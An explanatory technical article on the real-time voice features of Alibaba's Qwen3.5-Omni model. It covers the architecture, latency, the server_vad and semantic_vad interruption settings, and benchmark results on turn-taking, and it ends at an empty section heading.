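# Qwen3.5-Omni's real-time voice features: semantic interruption, voice cloning and voice control

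## What Alibaba released and how the model listens and speaks

Qwen3.5-Omni is an artificial intelligence model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. It takes in text, images, sound and video and answers in text or speech. Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the company's language models, released it on 30 March 2026.

Much of the model's work is on recordings, such as captioning a video or transcribing a meeting, but three of its new features are for live conversation. Semantic interruption is meant to stop the model talking when the user wants to say something, but not when the user coughs or murmurs "uh-huh". Voice cloning lets the model speak in a voice copied from a short recording. Voice control lets the user ask the model to change the volume, speed and emotion of its speech, for example to whisper.

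### The release and its terms

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) evaluates two versions, the large Plus and the smaller, quicker Flash. *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI* (Dogra, 2026), a press summary of Alibaba's launch post, also lists a third, Light. The model accepts up to 256,000 tokens of input (a token is the unit a language model works in, often a short word or a piece of one). That is enough for ten hours of audio, or 400 seconds of video at one frame a second. It recognises speech in 113 languages and dialects and speaks 36.

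Anyone could try the model in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, or in online demos. Developers reach it through two APIs, which let their own programs send requests to Alibaba's servers. One takes a finished recording and returns an answer. The other, for live conversation, keeps a connection open for up to two hours and carries sound both ways as it arrives. It can also take still images from a camera. On 31 March, *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, Alibaba Cloud's developer guide to this second API, described the service as a preview. It was free for the time being, apart from fees for tool calls, and available in two regions, Beijing and Singapore.

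Alibaba did not release the weights for Qwen3.5-Omni, the trained numbers that other people would need to run the model on their own machines. The company had earlier published weights for the predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, and for the Qwen3.5 text models, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*. Without the Qwen3.5-Omni weights, outsiders can test the model only as a service and cannot repeat the Qwen team's speed measurements on their own hardware.

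It is also a little unclear which features the realtime API had at launch. The Decoder reports that, according to the Qwen team, it had all of them. However, the feature list Alibaba Cloud had online the day after the launch includes semantic interruption, voice control and 55 ready-made voices, but not voice cloning.

Alibaba's headline claim was that Plus set the state of the art on 215 audio and audio-visual "subtasks". By The Decoder's breakdown, 156 of these are translation tasks and 43 are speech recognition tasks, each for a particular language, which leaves 16 benchmarks of other kinds. The results are good evidence that the model copes with many languages, but not much evidence of how well it handles live conversation.

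Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, in September 2026, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026), calls Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus the previous generation. Alibaba's separate line of voice models now includes Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time, according to the business news outlet 第一财经's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live 正式发布* (2026).

### One model in place of a chain

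Older voice assistants usually chain three separate programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The language model receives only the transcript, in which a sarcastic "great" is identical to a delighted one and a cough is either omitted or transcribed as a word. The synthesiser receives the text of the answer but no information about how the question sounded.

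Qwen3.5-Omni processes speech without first transcribing it. Dogra presents this as the main difference from older setups, where each kind of input often needed its own model. Although Qwen3.5-Omni is described as one model, the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists six modules: an audio encoder, a vision encoder, the Thinker (which takes in the input and writes the reply as text), the Talker (which turns that reply into speech), a small helper network for the Talker, and a decoder that produces the final sound. They form one model because of the information that passes between them. The Thinker works from the encoded sound, and the Talker receives the text of the reply, the earlier text of the conversation, and the Thinker's internal representations of what the user said and showed. A worried tone in the question can therefore, in principle, change the tone of the answer.

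The service retains one part of the older design, a separate speech recogniser. According to Alibaba Cloud's sample code, this recogniser, gummy-realtime-v1, transcribes what the user said if a developer wants a written record. The transcript may therefore differ from what the Thinker worked from, so it may not show a developer why the model misunderstood something.

Dropping the recogniser also has a drawback. Language models learn mostly from text, and they answer typed questions better than spoken ones. After the first round of fine-tuning, the Qwen team found that a "substantial gap" remained between their model's answers to audio and its answers to text, particularly in spoken dialogue. To address this, they gave the model each question in writing, took its answer, which was usually better, and trained it to give the same answer when the question came as audio. A chain of separate programs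 avoids this problem because its language model receives only text, but that text can contain the recogniser's mistakes.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a hotel guest takes four seconds to ask when the pool closes and whether children may use it. A device running Alibaba Cloud's sample code would record the question at 16,000 samples per second and send it in tenth-of-a-second chunks.

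On the server, software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a running picture of how strong the sound is at each pitch. As the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes it, the picture has 128 pitch bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds (ms), so 100 columns a second. The audio encoder then shrinks it sixteenfold along the time axis:

100 columns per second ÷ 16 = 6.25 audio tokens per second, or one token per 160 ms.

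At 6.25 tokens per second, the guest's question becomes 25 tokens. The same rate explains the ten-hour limit on audio, since 36,000 seconds become 225,000 tokens, which fits within the 256,000 the model accepts.

The Qwen team trained this encoder from scratch on 40 million hours of audio, paired with text from Qwen3-ASR, their own speech recogniser. The text was probably mostly transcripts. If so, this stage trained the encoder to preserve words but did little to make it preserve other information, such as the sighs and coughs the model has to handle. Later stages trained the encoder along with the rest of the model on broader audio data, so it could still have learned to preserve some of that information.

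The 25 tokens go to the Thinker, together with any text or camera images and the developer's written instructions (here, perhaps, to act as the hotel's receptionist). The Thinker is a large language model that started from the weights of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's text model. It is a mixture of experts, so only part of the network processes each token, which keeps a very large model affordable to run. It writes its answer one text token at a time.

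This half of the system does well on recordings. In the Qwen team's tests, Plus got 5.84% of words wrong when transcribing Chinese meetings, against 14.21% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored higher on VoiceBench, a test of answers to spoken questions (93.1 against 88.9), but slightly lower on a similar test, WildSpeech-Bench (75.4 against 76.3). All of these scores are based on the text a model writes after receiving a recording. They don't measure timing or what happens when somebody talks over the answer.

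The Talker, also a mixture of experts, turns the answer into speech tokens, numbers that each stand for a short slice of sound. A single number per slice would need an impossibly large menu of sounds to choose from, so the Qwen team use several layers of numbers, a method known as residual vector quantisation. Let *x* be the list of measurements that describes one slice. From a first menu, or codebook, the method picks the entry *c*₁ closest to *x*. This leaves an error, *x* − *c*₁. From a second codebook it picks the entry *c*₂ closest to that error, and so on, until after *K* codebooks

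*x* ≈ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ (with *k* = *K*).

For example, two hypothetical codebooks of 1,000 entries each could together express a million different sounds, while the system would store only 2,000 entries.

For each slice, the Talker makes the main prediction and the small helper network fills in the remaining layers. The decoder then converts the finished set of numbers into a waveform. It is causal, meaning it computes each slice only from that slice and earlier ones. The published timings imply that a slice lasts about 80 ms, since one Talker step in Plus takes 14.9 ms and a second of speech takes 0.187 seconds to generate.

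The Qwen team first trained the Talker to do this on more than 20 million hours of speech in many languages. They then continued its training on cleaner recordings, because the noisy ones had caused it to produce things that were not in the text. Next they tuned it on pairs of outputs that people had ranked, and finally on particular target speakers.

### How soon the answer starts

Each of these stages can start before the previous one finishes, so the guest can hear the start of an answer before the model has finished generating it. The audio encoder passes on its output in chunks, so the Thinker can process the beginning of the question while the guest is still talking and has only the last stretch left to process when the guest stops. The Talker starts on the first words of the reply while the Thinker is producing later ones. Because the decoder never needs to look ahead, it can release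 the first slice of sound as soon as the numbers for it are available.

The usual measure of the result is first-packet latency, the time from the end of the input to the first piece of audio that can be played. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives these figures, in milliseconds:

| Simultaneous users | Flash, audio input | Plus, audio input | Flash, video input | Plus, video input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
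| 1 | 235 | 435 | 426 | 651 |
| 4 | 298 | 619 | 891 | 1,515 |
| 8 | 352 | 955 | 1,625 | 1,980 |

With one user and no camera, both versions are fast, though neither is faster than Qwen3-Omni, which took 211 ms on audio according to The Decoder. Qwen3-Omni had 30 billion parameters, while the new family reaches into the hundreds of billions, so Plus is probably slower to start because of its size. With eight users, the delay in Plus more than doubles, and with video it reaches almost two seconds.

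In Plus, the Thinker takes 162 ms to produce its first text token, the Talker takes 54 ms to produce its first chunk of audio, and the decoder takes 3 to 5 ms. Together that is about 220 ms, half of the 435 ms total. The Qwen team warn that the stage times don't simply add up, because text and speech share one interleaved stream. A plausible explanation is that the Talker needs several text tokens before it can produce anything playable, and each further token takes 17.4 ms in Plus and 5.6 ms in Flash. The team also advise against comparing the two versions strictly, because they allocated different hardware to each.

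Once speech has started, Plus needs 0.187 seconds of computing to generate each second of speech, which is about five times faster than playback. With eight users, it is still three times faster. If the voice stutters halfway through a sentence, the network connection is a more likely cause than the model.

The Qwen team call the latency figures "theoretical". They measured them on an in-house version of vLLM, a program for running language models, with special acceleration for the helper network and the decoder, and they don't name the hardware. The figures exclude internet delay in both directions, queueing at a busy server, and buffering on the user's device.

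They also leave out the time it takes to detect that the user has finished speaking. Under automatic turn detection, the server starts a reply only after a set period of silence, which is 800 ms in Alibaba Cloud's sample settings. With that added to the table's figures, the hotel guest waits roughly 1,035 ms for Flash or 1,235 ms for Plus before any network delay, and the silence is the largest part of that wait. A developer can shorten the silence, at the risk that the model starts to answer while the guest is only pausing to think, or can disable automatic detection and have the guest hold down a button while speaking.

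### Which mechanism serves which feature

The technical novelty that got the most attention at launch was ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), a rule that keeps text and speech tokens in step as the Talker works. The Decoder calls it the biggest technical upgrade. Since it arrived together with the three conversational features, it would be natural to suppose that it makes them possible. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not support that. It credits ARIA with steadier and more natural speech (fewer skipped words, mispronunciations and garbled numbers), and it credits other mechanisms with the rest:

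| Feature | Mechanism the Qwen team credit | How much they explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic interruption | "Native turn-taking intent recognition" | The name only |
| Voice cloning | A system prompt for the Talker | What the prompt can contain: a description in words, and speech tokens |
| Voice control | The same system prompt, plus context from the Thinker | The two inputs, but not the path from a spoken request to a changed voice |
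| Stable, natural speech | ARIA | The rule itself |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation begins. Language models have long had them, but the Talker now has its own, which specifies the voice it should produce. This is how it can adopt a voice from a user's short sample without further training.

Alibaba's launch post, as Dogra recounts it, agrees with the technical report on the features and uses the same phrase for interruption. Dogra doesn't mention ARIA and describes voice cloning only from the user's side, where the user uploads a voice and the assistant answers in it.

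Interruption is the least explained feature. The technical report's chapters on architecture and training describe no module that recognises when a user wants to take the turn, and no data for teaching the model to do so. The last stage of the Thinker's training aims to improve conversation by rewarding good behaviour over many turns, but the problems the Qwen team name there are switching languages by accident, falling out of character and losing track of instructions. The word "native" suggests that the ability is part of the model rather than a separate filter in front of it. But the realtime API still has a conventional voice activity detector, which uses sound to decide when someone starts and stops speaking. This is the only type of automatic turn detection in Alibaba Cloud's sample settings.

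## Semantic interruption: telling a real interruption from a cough or an "uh-huh"

While the model is telling the hotel guest about the pool, the guest might cough, say "uh-huh", start a new question or speak to a child, and the service has to decide whether to stop talking. Later, when the guest is speaking and goes quiet, the service has to decide whether the guest has finished or is only pausing.

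The service can get either decision wrong independently of the other. If it misjudges a sound, it stops talking for a cough or talks over a user who is trying to correct it. If it misjudges a pause, it cuts the user off or leaves an awkward silence. The name "semantic interruption" refers to the decision to stop talking, but Alibaba's documentation defines the corresponding setting mainly by how it detects the end of the user's speech, so it is somewhat unclear how much the setting helps with interruptions.

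### Turns, backchannels and barge-ins

*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on the subject back to a 1974 paper by Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. That paper describes conversation as a series of units, with rules for who speaks after each one. A unit is any stretch of talk that could be a complete turn, such as a sentence or a single "yes". Listeners can often tell from grammar and intonation that a unit is about to end, so they can have their answer ready, while simple software detects only the silence that follows.

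In a barge-in, a guest says something like "Wait, I meant the gym" while the system is speaking and expects it to stop and listen. In a backchannel, the guest says "mm-hm" or "right" to show attention and expects the explanation to continue. *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from the Qwen team, distinguishes the two by intent. An interruption introduces something new that warrants the other speaker giving way, while a backchannel acknowledges or agrees without changing the direction of the conversation. Loudness doesn't matter under this definition, so a whispered "wait" is an interruption even though a loud "yes, right, right" is not.

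*JoyAI-Talker* (2026), a paper on another conversational voice model, uses a test with four kinds of overlapping speech: a real interruption ("Wait, I want to..."), a backchannel ("uh-huh"), a remark to someone else ("Hey Grandma...") and background speech. Only the real interruption should stop the reply. Some utterances change partway through. For example, "Uh-huh, right, but is it heated?" starts as a backchannel and becomes an interruption at "but".

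A full-duplex system can listen while it speaks. The connection to Qwen3.5-Omni is full duplex, since a device can keep sending sound during a reply. But Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, point out that the model's developers don't claim full duplex for the model itself.

### Detection by sound alone

Unless a developer chooses otherwise, Alibaba's realtime API relies on its conventional voice activity detector, which appears in the settings as server_vad. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime client events*, it has two main controls:

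- The threshold, from −1 to 1, sets how clear and loud a sound must be to count as speech. The default is 0.5. A lower value picks up fainter sounds, including noise.
- The silence duration, from 200 to 6,000 ms, sets how long the user must be quiet before the model replies. The default is 800 ms.

When the detector classifies a sound during a reply as speech, the server stops the reply and notifies the device that the user has started speaking. The device then has to discard any speech it has received but not yet played, which may be several seconds' worth because Plus generates speech about five times faster than it plays. The Java sample program in Alibaba Cloud's current guide does this, but the Python sample for automatic detection does not, so a program copied from the Python sample would probably keep playing the reply for a while after the server had stopped.

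With this design, an "uh-huh" stops the reply because it is speech. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the threshold filters by volume and clarity, and a real "wait" can be quieter than a hearty "right". Xia and colleagues tested a detector that reacted to any speech, and it stopped wrongly in most cases.

Adding a speech recogniser gives only limited help. *F-Actor* (2026), a paper on controlling how voice models behave in conversation, compares several ways of finding interruptions and backchannels (such as "uh-huh") in finished dialogues. The sounds were so short that the software sometimes failed to transcribe or timestamp them. The best method classified about 79% of each correctly, even with access to the whole dialogue, which a live service doesn't have.

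### What a shorter wait costs

The same detector determines when the user has finished speaking. By default, Plus waits for 800 ms of silence and then takes 435 ms to produce the first audio, so its reply starts 1,235 ms after the user stops. With the minimum silence of 200 ms, the total falls to 635 ms, about half.

The cost falls on people who pause. Suppose the guest says "My booking number is four seven", looks at a phone for one second, and then reads out the rest. Ignoring network delay and the time the detector needs to react, this is what happens with Plus:

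| Silence setting | Wait after a finished sentence | Effect of the one-second pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 ms | 635 ms | The model talks for about 365 ms before the guest resumes |
| 500 ms | 935 ms | The model starts to talk just before the guest resumes |
| 800 ms | 1,235 ms | The model stays quiet, but the server splits the sentence into two turns |
| 1,500 ms | 1,935 ms | None |

At the default setting, the guest may not notice anything. The server has accepted "My booking number is four seven" as a finished turn, but it cancels the reply when the guest resumes, before any of it plays. The rest of the number arrives as a new turn, and the model has to put the two together. If the pause lasts longer than 1,235 ms, the guest hears a reply based on only half of the booking number.

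People who stutter, are speaking a foreign language or are reading out something unfamiliar often need to pause that long, so a setting that feels brisk to one user cuts off another. Alibaba Cloud suggests 500 to 600 ms for short answers, such as when a bank verifies a customer's details. Developers can change the settings during a session, so the hotel could allow a longer silence just after asking for a booking number, then return to a shorter one.

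Lu and colleagues describe earlier voice systems that waited for a fixed silence of about 300 ms, which worked acceptably for spoken commands but badly for everything else.

### The semantic_vad setting

When Qwen3.5-Omni came out, it was unclear whether developers could use semantic interruption. Alibaba Cloud's guide of 31 March advertised it, but a comment next to the detection type in the guide's sample settings read "Must be set to server_vad".

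Alibaba may have forgotten to update the comment. In Alibaba Cloud's *Java SDK* guide of 15 March, which covers earlier models, server_vad was the only choice. The sample settings of 31 March also still used Cherry, the previous model's default voice, whereas Qwen3.5-Omni's default is now Tina. But semantic interruption may also have worked only in Qwen Chat at first, or it may have worked under the server_vad setting.

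The current documentation dates from September or later, since it covers Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. It lists a second type, semantic_vad, for Qwen3.5-Omni as well. Alibaba Cloud recommends semantic_vad for Qwen3.5-Omni, but the default is still server_vad, so a developer who doesn't change the settings probably doesn't get the feature Alibaba advertised.

Alibaba Cloud says semantic_vad detects the end of speech "based on semantic validity, filtering out backchannels and background noise". It doesn't explain what makes speech semantically valid. Presumably the speech has to contribute something to the conversation, so semantic_vad ignores coughs and murmurs.

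The definition concerns the end of speech, but the filter apparently also affects interruptions. Alibaba describes its customer service variant, semantic_vad_ec, as detecting speech more readily than semantic_vad when the user wants to interrupt, which makes sense only if semantic_vad blocks some interruptions. However, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime Python SDK* guide describes interruption the same way for both types, with the reply stopping immediately if the user starts speaking.

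OpenAI also has a setting called semantic_vad, but it does something else. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a classifier that estimates from the user's words how likely it is that they have finished. If the probability is high, the model can answer without waiting. If it is low, as after a trailing "ummm", the model waits longer, up to a limit of two, four or eight seconds, depending on how eager the developer sets it to be. This partly solves the problem of the booking number. Alibaba's example for semantic_vad still includes a fixed silence of 800 ms. If that silence works as it does in server_vad, the guest waits 1.2 seconds even after an obviously complete sentence.

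OpenAI's setting seems worse at ignoring backchannels such as "uh-huh", which Alibaba's is meant to handle well. By default, it cancels the reply as soon as it detects the start of speech, and OpenAI describes no exception for backchannels.

Alibaba explains the filter more fully for another of its products, the Qwen-Audio-Realtime models, which have a setting called smart_turn that combines sound and meaning. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio-Realtime WebSocket access*, a "嗯" (the Mandarin "mm") neither starts a turn nor stops the model's speech. The server only sends the device a transcript, marked as ambient sound. If the server has already reported the start of speech and then detects that the user wasn't taking a turn, it marks the turn as invalid and generates no reply.

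Alibaba doesn't specify when Qwen3.5-Omni's server reports the start of speech under semantic_vad. The timing matters because the Java sample clears its stored audio as soon as that report arrives. If the server sends the report before it determines whether the sound is a real interruption, an "uh-huh" will still cut out part of the reply, even if the server then classifies the sound correctly.

Alibaba Cloud acknowledges that semantic_vad's filtering can also make it fail to respond to short but valid answers such as "yes" or "可以" ("that's fine"). The company's remedy, semantic_vad_ec, works only with Qwen3.8. Developers who choose semantic_vad for Qwen3.5-Omni also can't set the model to prompt a user who has been silent for a set time, between 5 and 30 seconds, because that option works only with server_vad.

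### Where the decision might be made

The phrase "native turn-taking intent recognition" in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not specify what data the Qwen team used, what rule determines when a recognised intent stops the reply, or whether the model itself or a separate component makes that decision. Other developers have given differing answers to these questions for their own systems.

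Xia and colleagues' detector comes from the same team and the same month. It is a small, separate model made up of an audio encoder and a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, and its only input is the user's audio.

For training data, they took conversations in Chinese and English and had larger Qwen models mark the word where a speaker moves from acknowledging to saying something new. In "Uh-huh, right, but is it heated?", the mark would fall at "but". Alignment software then found when that word starts in the recording. They cut each recording off at random points and labelled a clip "interrupt" if it ended after the mark and "continue" if it ended before. They also moved the mark one word later, here to "is", so the detector would learn to wait for a little more evidence. They took extra clips that ended near the mark, where the two cases are hardest to tell apart.

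The detector checks everything the user has said so far each time a new chunk of sound arrives. Its result can switch back and forth when the evidence is ambiguous, so it stops the reply only after three "interrupt" results in a row. This rule delays the stop by two chunks after the first of those results, which would be 320 ms with 160 ms chunks.

There is no evidence that Qwen3.5-Omni uses this detector. Xia and colleagues describe building it into a complete voice system as future work.

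MinMo, an earlier voice model from a different team at Alibaba, places the decision closer to the language model. Lu and colleagues describe a small predictor that uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the system should reply or wait when it is silent, and whether it should stop or continue when it is speaking. MinMo's developers trained the predictor on 4,000 hours of real and simulated dialogue, labelled automatically with simple rules. A similar predictor would fit easily into Qwen3.5-Omni, whose Talker already reads the Thinker's internal representations.

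In *DuplexSLA* (2026), the language model itself decides whether the user is interrupting. It works in steps of 160 ms and can output action labels alongside its speech. If the user says "You are right, but the project schedule is tight...", the model outputs an "interrupt" label and goes silent within a few steps. The argument for this design is that a separate detector adds delay and limits the system to the distinctions the detector can express. But Lu and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 which argue that separate components are just as competitive on speed and engineering cost, and make it easier for developers to see why the system made a decision.

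Qwen3.5-Omni seems more likely to use a separate detector in the API, although the word "native" suggests that it belongs with *DuplexSLA*. In the settings, semantic_vad is an alternative to server_vad with the same two controls, and Alibaba offers it for a later model too. Alibaba Cloud also doesn't charge for silence that the server has filtered out, so some component seems to process the sound before it reaches the Thinker. The detector could still draw on the model's internal state, as MinMo's predictor does. Qwen Chat may work differently.

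### Hard cases

Some sounds, such as the word "no", would be difficult for any of these designs. If the model says "You don't need to book" and the guest says "no", the guest is agreeing, and the model can carry on. If the model says "I'll book you in for seven" and the guest says "no", it should stop. To tell these apart, the service has to compare the word with what it was saying at that moment. The detector that Xia and colleagues built can't do this because it receives only the guest's side of the conversation. The Thinker has the text of its own reply, but it writes faster than the speech plays, so its text may be well past the sentence the guest is answering. It would also need to track how much of the reply the guest had heard.

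A guest who says "wait" wants the model to stop but may not want an answer. With server_vad, the reply stops and the server starts another after 800 ms of silence, so a guest who wanted a moment to think gets about 1.2 seconds. Lu and colleagues describe a detector, Easy Turn, that has a separate category for "wait" alongside finished speech, unfinished speech and backchannels. Alibaba mentions no such category for semantic_vad. A detector that has learned to wait for a second word may also have trouble with a lone "wait".

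A system can sometimes tell from the words that a speaker has paused to think and hasn't finished. "I'd like a room for..." is plainly unfinished, so the system can wait. "I'd like a room", followed a second later by "for three nights", is harder, because the first part could be a complete turn. Intonation may be a better clue here. FastTurn, another detector in the survey, combines a running transcript with pitch, pauses and rhythm.

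During an explanation, "yes" is usually a backchannel, but after "Shall I book it?" it is the answer. A filter that drops short acknowledgements without checking whether the model has just asked a question will lose some answers. This may be why semantic_vad misses short answers.

Someone else in the room may say something meaningful that isn't meant for the model. A filter for coughs and murmurs isn't designed to reject a child asking the guest, "Can we go swimming now?" For the Qwen-Audio-Realtime models, developers can supply recordings of the intended speakers so that the server can recognise their voices, but voice recognition alone wouldn't exclude the guest's reply to the child. The newest version of smart_turn also makes more use of the conversation's context to ignore unrelated remarks. Alibaba Cloud lists these options only for the Qwen-Audio-Realtime models, not for Qwen3.5-Omni.

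The model can also interrupt itself. If the device plays the reply through a loudspeaker, the microphone may pick it up and send it back to the server as speech. Judging the meaning doesn't prevent this, because the reply is meaningful speech. Alibaba Cloud therefore advises developers to use headphones. Echo cancellation, which removes the device's own output from the microphone signal, can also solve the problem. According to Alibaba Cloud, it is built into WebRTC, a standard for live calls in web browsers. The guide mentions nothing similar for WebSocket, the type of connection most of its sample programs use, so a hotel that ran the model in a lobby kiosk over WebSocket would probably have to add its own echo cancellation.

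Backchannels also differ between languages. Japanese listeners often say "hai", literally "yes", to show that they are following. A Mandarin speaker who agrees with "You don't need to book" can say "对" ("right") where an English speaker would say "no". Alibaba doesn't list the languages in which semantic_vad works. Xia and colleagues trained their detector on Chinese and English only. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the audio encoder's data is 35% Chinese, 35% English and 30% other languages. If the data on interruptions had a similar balance, the filter is probably least reliable in the languages with the least data, where it could mistake a murmur for a word or ignore a short "wait".

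## How well AI systems handle interruptions

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* claims leading results on 215 subtasks and benchmarks in "understanding, reasoning, and interaction", but it gives no score for interruptions or turn-taking. Even the tests closest to live conversation, such as VoiceBench, grade only the content of a model's answers.

A good VoiceBench score is weak evidence of good timing. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a paper on one of Alibaba's later voice models, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest VoiceBench score of four systems (83.4). It was still the best of the four at staying quiet during pauses in real conversations, and at starting to speak once the user had finished.

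The Qwen team could have used an existing test, *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025), which came out eight months before the release and has three authors who work at Alibaba. *FD-Bench* simulated 293 conversations containing 1,200 interruptions. All three open systems tested had trouble, such as failing to respond to interruptions, when disruptions were frequent or the sound was noisy.

### How the tests work

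Researchers have not settled on one way to test live conversation, according to *What Did I Just Say?* (2026), but the Full-Duplex-Bench (FDB) series is among the most widely used. The tester plays a recording of a user to the system and records what the system says and when. Software then scores the result. Versions 1.0 and 1.5 cover these situations, with clip counts from *DiffuPlex* (2026):

| Version | What happens in the clip | Clips | What the system should do |
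| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | The user pauses but hasn't finished | 353 | Stay quiet |
| 1.0 | The user finishes | 119 | Start to speak |
| 1.0 | The user talks at length | 55 | Murmur "mm-hm" at most |
| 1.0 | The user interrupts | 200 | Take the turn and answer |
| 1.5 | The user interrupts | 200 | Stop and answer |
| 1.5 | The user says "uh-huh" | 98 | Carry on |
| 1.5 | The user has a side conversation | 100 | Carry on |
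| 1.5 | Other people talk in the background | 100 | Carry on |

In version 1.0, 216 of the pauses and all the finished turns come from recordings of natural conversations. The other 137 pauses and all the interruptions are synthetic speech. The main measure is the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the system takes the turn. The rate should be high when the user has finished or is interrupting, and low when the user is only pausing.

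The word "backchannel" can mislead anyone comparing scores. In version 1.0, it refers to the system's own murmurs while the user is speaking, as *TASTE2* (2026) explains. A good backchannel score in that version therefore doesn't show that the system can keep talking through a user's "uh-huh".

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests what a voice system does when simulated speech overlaps with its own. It sorts the system's behavior into four categories. "Respond" means the system reacts to the new speech, "resume" means it continues what it was saying, and "uncertain" and "unknown" cover the rest. The benchmark also measures how long the system takes to stop talking and how long it takes to answer.

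The user's speech is recorded, so every system gets the same test, but the user can't react to what the system says. This makes it hard to test cases like the hotel guest's "no", whose meaning depends on the sentence before it. The clips are also in English, so they don't test how a system handles a Mandarin "嗯" or a Japanese "hai".

Newer tests address some of this. Version 2 of FDB replaces the recording with an automated examiner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, which holds a whole conversation. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that this makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what GPT-Realtime can do. InteractionBench, which *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) uses, keeps the recordings but also checks whether the system gives the right answer. *What Did I Just Say?* tests whether a model keeps track of how much of its reply it has spoken. This would be a useful test for Qwen3.5-Omni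 because its Thinker writes well ahead of the audio.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose hotel guests make 100 sounds while the model is talking, of which 80 are backchannels and 20 are real interruptions. One system never stops talking. Another stops for all 20 interruptions but also wrongly stops for 25 backchannels.

| | Backchannels handled correctly | Interruptions handled correctly | All sounds handled correctly |
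| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never stops | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Sometimes stops too readily | 55 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 75% |

The first system has the better overall score, even though no guest can correct it. Separate rates for the two kinds of sound make this problem obvious.

Separate rates can also mislead if they leave out response time. *D2* (2026), a paper on turning ordinary voice models into full-duplex ones, reports that the model BayLing-Duplex took the turn after 100% of interruptions but needed 5.19 seconds on average to do so. The model also started talking in more than a quarter of the pauses where it should have waited.

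### Independent tests of Qwen3.5-Omni

Independent testers don't appear to have published an interruption score for Qwen3.5-Omni either. The most relevant results are in the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The leaderboard has "conversational dynamics" scores for 37 models, but the entries for the realtime versions of Plus and Flash are blank.

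That column uses part of FDB. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, it covers pauses, finished turns, interruptions and users' backchannels. These are some of the leaderboard's results:

| System | Conversational dynamics | Time to first audio | Arena rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 98.9% | 8.83 s | None |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime-Plus | 98.4% | 1.54 s | 798 |
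| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 97.3% | 1.24 s | 1,037 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 97.0% | 0.81 s | 1,059 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% | 1.18 s | 1,074 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 72.7% | 4.82 s | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 72.3% | 0.96 s | 1,089 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | None | 2.64 s | 843 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | None | 0.79 s | 832 |

The 2.64 seconds for Plus is about six times the 435 ms that the Qwen team calculated. The default 800 ms of silence probably doesn't explain the difference. Flash started after a total of 0.79 seconds, less than the silence alone, so the measurement probably excludes the silence. Internet delay and busy servers may account for some of the gap, though they would presumably slow Flash too. Whatever the cause, 435 ms isn't a reliable figure for developers to plan around.

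The arena rating comes from live conversations. A participant carries out the same task with two systems, without knowing which is which, and then chooses the better one. One of the 35 tasks is close to the hotel example, since it involves asking about a pool's Sunday hours, family prices and towels. The scale gives OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 a rating of 1,000. By the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that a participant would prefer Plus to it is

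1 ÷ (1 + 10^((1000 − 843) ÷ 400)) ≈ 29%.

Plus also completed only 62.0% of the arena tasks that require an action, such as making a booking, and Flash completed 29.1%. GPT-Realtime-2, in its "High" setting, completed 89.8%. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives 95% confidence intervals of 56.4% to 67.2% for Plus and 24.0% to 34.8% for Flash, so the gap between the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use Qwen3.5-Omni as a receptionist, but they don't isolate the effect of interruptions, because a system can also fail a booking by mishearing a date or calling the wrong tool.

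Arena ratings are another reason not to rely too much on conversational dynamics scores. Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime-Plus has the second-highest dynamics score but the lowest arena rating on the leaderboard, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) has the highest arena rating despite one of the weaker dynamics scores. People may care more about the voice or the quality of the answers, or the clips may not resemble how they talk to these systems.

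In June 2026, conversational dynamics made up a third of the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) had just launched. The current index counts arena preference and task success instead. Many recent systems score above 90% on the conversational dynamics test, so it may no longer distinguish them well.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a version of Qwen3.5-Omni's predecessor, scored 72.7%. If the score is a plain average of the four tests, a system could reach 73% by scoring 97% on three of them and failing every backchannel. There is no evidence that Qwen3-Omni-Flash failed this way, but one would expect this pattern from a system that stops for any speech.

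### Alibaba's later voice models

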